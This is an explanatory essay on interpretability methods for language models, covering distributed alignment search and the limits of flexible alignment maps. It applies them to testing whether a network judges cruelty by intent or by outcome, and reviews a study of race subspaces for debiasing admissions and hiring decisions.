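The narrator's disapproval is itself a fact about the narrator, so a subspace might record who disapproves of what without containing any evaluation by the network. The researcher could instead change Anna's situation. The philosopher Simon Blackburn observes that "frugal" becomes a criticism of someone whose main job is hospitality, so Anna's low spending would be admirable when she is a student saving for rent and a fault when she is a professional host. But this changes a fact too. As Roberts notes, most philosophers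 accept that two cases can't differ in value without differing in some other respect, so no pair of texts can change only the evaluation if the same standards apply to both. A swap inside the network can change only the evaluation, provided that the network stores it separately. A subspace found by changing the narrator would be better evidence of a separate evaluation if it also worked when the situation changed.

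The same design extends to cruelty. A teacher who makes a child stand in the corner for an hour may seem strict to one parent and cruel to another, and a teacher who never punishes anyone may seem forgiving or lax. If "stingy" and "cruel" contain the same thin evaluation, the swap that turns "frugal" into "stingy" should also turn "strict" into "cruel". If the swap fails, that would count against a shared evaluation but not against separability, because some separabilists think each thick concept contains its own way of being bad.

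## Can a high score show which conception a network uses?

Every swap, including the one that might turn "frugal" into "stingy", depends on an alignment map. Researchers usually train this map to produce the answers that the high-level model predicts. If the map is flexible enough, the training can succeed even if the network doesn't use the concept.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of an IIA of 100%, which is that the high-level model exactly abstracts the network. This is true relative to one map. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild conditions, researchers who may use any map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it.

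### How a map can supply the answers

Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation in DAS with any function that has an inverse, however complicated. Their theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
2. Different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that clearly leads to it.
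4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers are the same as the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in practice. They also prove that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely meet the second condition if we ignore rounding.

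For a single variable C in a single layer, the proof works as follows:

1. Give each hidden state that an input produces a code, which is a list of numbers. Choose the codes so that every number in the list identifies the input by itself. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.
2. Let the first number stand for C. A swap then combines the source's first number with the base's other numbers. If the two inputs differ, no ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for.
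3. The combination identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap. Choose an unused hidden state that leads the network to this answer. There is always one left, because each answer has more hidden states than there are combinations.

For an algorithm with several variables, the proof repeats these steps layer by layer. The resulting map contains the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs, and the network only has to turn the chosen state into that answer.

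### High scores in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using reversible neural networks as maps. They could make these networks more flexible by adding layers or units.

One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable: whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. The researchers tested language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with a flexible map, IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size.

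They also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

On the equality task from the first DAS experiments, the most flexible maps scored over 80% on untrained networks. In trained networks, the equality variables seemed easier to find in early layers than in the third when the maps were linear, but flexible maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. So a conclusion about where a network stores a variable can depend on the kind of map used.

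However, a third algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states contained the object's identity but that the maps were too small to use it. So a low score with a flexible map is also weak evidence that a variable is absent.

### Two conceptions, one network

Suppose a network judges cruelty by intent. With a flexible map, how well could the outcome model score on it?

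The fifth condition fails here, because the network's ordinary answers about the hens and the taunt contradict the outcome model. But this costs the model very little. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and no map can correct the answer. For every other pair, the answer key still works. With N inputs, of which d get the wrong ordinary answer according to the model, the highest possible score over all pairs is

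$$\text{maximum IIA}=1-\frac{d}{N^2}$$

The four acts and two wordings give eight inputs, and the outcome model is wrong about four of them. Its maximum IIA is still 1 − 4/64, or about 94%, although it scored only 50% when the swap moved the network's own value of C. This is one reason to compare each conception with the network's ordinary answers before training a map. The network's answer of "no" to "Is keeping the hens cruel?" is evidence against the outcome model, whatever its IIA.

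Ordinary answers can't distinguish the intent model from a model that first reaches the outcome verdict and then reverses it when intended and actual suffering differ. The second model changes its verdict from "cruel" to "not cruel" for the hens, and from "not cruel" to "cruel" for the taunt. Its final verdicts always match those of the intent model.

Swaps should distinguish the two models. If the source is the hens and the base is the plants, the intent model predicts "not cruel". In the other model, the swap puts the outcome verdict "cruel" into the plants case. Intended and actual suffering agree there, so the model doesn't reverse the verdict and predicts "cruel". But if the network meets the theorem's conditions, each model has a map that gives it an IIA of 100%. With perfect scores, one researcher could report that the network judges by intent, and another that it judges by outcome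 and then reverses the verdict when intended and actual suffering differ.

The two scores come from different maps. If both models are scored with the same map and the answers are yes or no, each swap from the hens into the plants matches one model's prediction and contradicts the other's, so they cannot both score perfectly. Researchers should therefore also score each conception with the map they trained for the other.

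### Keeping the map linear

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. A rotation can't assign an arbitrary hidden state to each combination of base and source inputs, so the proof no longer works.

This remedy assumes that the network stores the concept linearly, meaning along one or more directions in its state. Sutter and colleagues see no reason to expect this in general, because networks compute non-linear functions. Geiger and colleagues discuss small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a length along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, so exchanging directions can't change one without the other.

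There are also reasons to favour linear maps. A later part of a network can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly. In the Pythia experiment, the linear maps' score rose roughly in step with the network's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally explain why it should count as evidence. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

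Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. A small example shows how this might happen with cruelty. Let i and a be 1 if an act involves intended and actual suffering, and 0 otherwise. A network stores the pair (i, 2a) and answers "cruel" if the first number is above 0.5. Actual suffering therefore has no effect on its ordinary answers. Now swap along the direction (1, 2). The first number becomes

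$$i_b+\frac{(i_s-i_b)+4(a_s-a_b)}{5}$$

When the plants are the base, using the hens as the source gives 0.8 and using the taunt gives 0.2. The network answers "cruel" for the hens and "not cruel" for the taunt, as the outcome model predicts. The swap has turned a difference in actual suffering into a change in the number that records intent.

The outcome model scores 75% over all 16 pairs. It gets all eight pairs right when the base is the cat or the plants, but only four of eight when the base is the hens or the taunt. A researcher who used disputed acts only as sources would therefore get a perfect score for the wrong conception, using a one-dimensional linear map. Testing new acts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same direction works for them too. Disputed acts have to serve as bases as well.

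*Parasite Features* still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, because a network may store the real feature non-linearly. More flexible maps are less likely to miss the concept but more likely to produce false positives.

### What makes a model explanatory

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They accept that if we allow every map, a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. But they think this minimal notion of implementation is still useful, because each map gives an experimenter control over the network. Someone with the map for the outcome-and-correction model could change the network's answers exactly as that model predicts.

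But they don't think every such model is a good explanation. Besides explaining a fixed list of answers, we usually want to know what a network will do in cases we haven't observed or after further training, and the task often has no precise boundary. Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). If we explain her success by saying that she compares the two relations, we expect her to succeed with arrows as well as faces. If she fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

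The same standard applies to cruelty. Suppose a new act is a prank meant to humiliate someone, but that person finds it funny. The intent model predicts how a swap from this act will change the answer about the plants. An answer key built from the old acts has no entry for the prank, so its success on those acts gives no reason to trust it on the prank.

Sutter and colleagues found a failure of this kind: the flexible maps had a low IIA when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training data. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so holding back some sentences at random would not have revealed the problem. For cruelty, the equivalent of a new name is a new act, rather than a new description of torturing the cat.

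More than one explanation can meet this standard. Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. They suggest using stricter criteria and stating explicitly what an explanation is for. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a given network and causal model.

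Finding a subspace for the intent conception doesn't rule out another for the outcome conception. A network might use intent when asked whom to blame and actual suffering when asked which practices to ban. A combined model could describe such a network, but the researcher would have to test both kinds of question to find out whether the network uses both conceptions.

### A subspace for race

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests how far a subspace for race, a socially contested category, generalizes to new settings. Nguyen and Tan asked two small language models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, whether to admit applicants to 20 universities or hire them for 40 kinds of job. Each profile listed the applicant's qualifications and a name that suggested whether the applicant was Asian, Black,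 Latino or White.

The researchers used DAS but didn't write down a theory of how the models take race into account. The expected answer after a swap was the one the model gave when they replaced the applicant's name with the source applicant's. They balanced the pairs by how the answer should change, so a subspace with no effect would score about 50%. Gemma's best IIA was 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring, and LLaMA's was 72%. The subspaces were large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072.

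Nguyen and Tan measured bias by comparing decisions about applicants with the same qualifications but different races. Their score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100, so it runs from 0 to 50. They replaced the content of the race subspace with its average over all races. Gemma's bias fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring, and acceptance rates rose by 5 and 2 percentage points. Telling Gemma not to discriminate had raised its bias in both tasks. In LLaMA, the averaging reduced bias by 32% for admissions but didn't work for hiring.

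They next took a subspace that they had trained on Gemma's admissions decisions and used it in three other settings.

| New setting | Bias before | Bias after averaging race | Change in acceptance rate | Bias after removing a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points | 4.0 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points | 6.5 |
| Admissions, race stated in the profile | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points | 23.0 |

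Nguyen and Tan count only hiring as a success. With the bulleted list, bias fell because Gemma rejected almost everyone. With race stated, averaging Gemma's whole state in that layer reduced bias to 5.1, so the race subspace had little advantage. Even the hiring result is weaker than it looks, because removing a random subspace reduced bias by 46%, compared with 63% for averaging race. IIA also carried over poorly, since the race subspace did no better than a random one with the list or with race stated.

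The third setting may not test the same variable. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names in the original task, but only 19% of those whose profile stated they were White. Race suggested by a name and race stated in a profile had very different effects, so one subspace may be unable to represent both. An act that a narrator only describes and one that the narrator calls cruel could differ in the same way.

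For tests of moral concepts, the failure on the bulleted list is the most worrying result. The applicants' qualifications and names were of the same kind as before, and the main changes were to the layout and the instructions. The new instructions gave an acceptance rate of 20% instead of 1% and told Gemma to "consider carefully" instead of to "be very selective". The layout alone may therefore not explain the failure, but neither change affects what race an applicant's name suggests. A subspace for the intent conception that works on stories could similarly fail when the same acts are presented as a list of facts, or when the instructions change. Testing the subspace only on new acts in the old prompt would not reveal this.

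### Controls for comparing conceptions

A researcher who wants to know whether a network judges cruelty by intent or by outcome can use these controls:

- Use the same family of maps, the same number of dimensions, the same amount of data and the same number of training runs for each conception. Otherwise a higher score may only reflect a more flexible map or a longer search.
- Repeat the search on untrained networks with the same architecture. They have learned nothing about cruelty, so a high score there must come from the map and whatever the random weights happen to provide.
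- Shuffle the labels, so that each act gets a value of C at random and the number of cruel acts stays the same. If a map fits these values as well as it fits the intent conception, it could have fitted almost any conception.
- Keep back acts on which the conceptions differ, and use them both as sources and as bases. The conceptions make the same predictions for agreed sources, and agreed bases can hide a direction that only imitates the concept.
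- Change the format and the instructions as well as the acts, because a subspace may work only with prompts like those in the training data.

The comparison with shuffled labels comes from research on probes, where a flexible classifier can memorise labels that the network doesn't contain. It is most useful on new descriptions of the training acts, where it shows how much the map has memorised. It is too easy to pass on acts outside the training data, because no map can predict their random labels.

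An untrained network's score isn't an upper limit on what the map can contribute. In the Pythia experiment, flexible maps scored lower on the two smallest models after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that training had made these models' hidden states harder to tell apart. A trained network could therefore score lower than an untrained one for reasons unrelated to cruelty.

Suppose the intent model scores 95% on the training acts and the outcome model 93%, both with flexible maps. These scores hardly distinguish the two conceptions. On new disputed acts, the intent model still scores 90%, but the outcome model falls to 52%. These results suggest that the outcome map memorised its answers, while the intent map captures something the network also uses for new acts.

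If both conceptions still do well, the researcher can report how complex a map each one needs. The intent model might reach 90% accuracy with a linear map, while the outcome model needs an eight-layer map to do the same. This would not prove that the network uses intent, because it could store actual suffering in a form that only a complicated map can find. Sutter and colleagues also found no principled rule for trading a map's simplicity against its accuracy.
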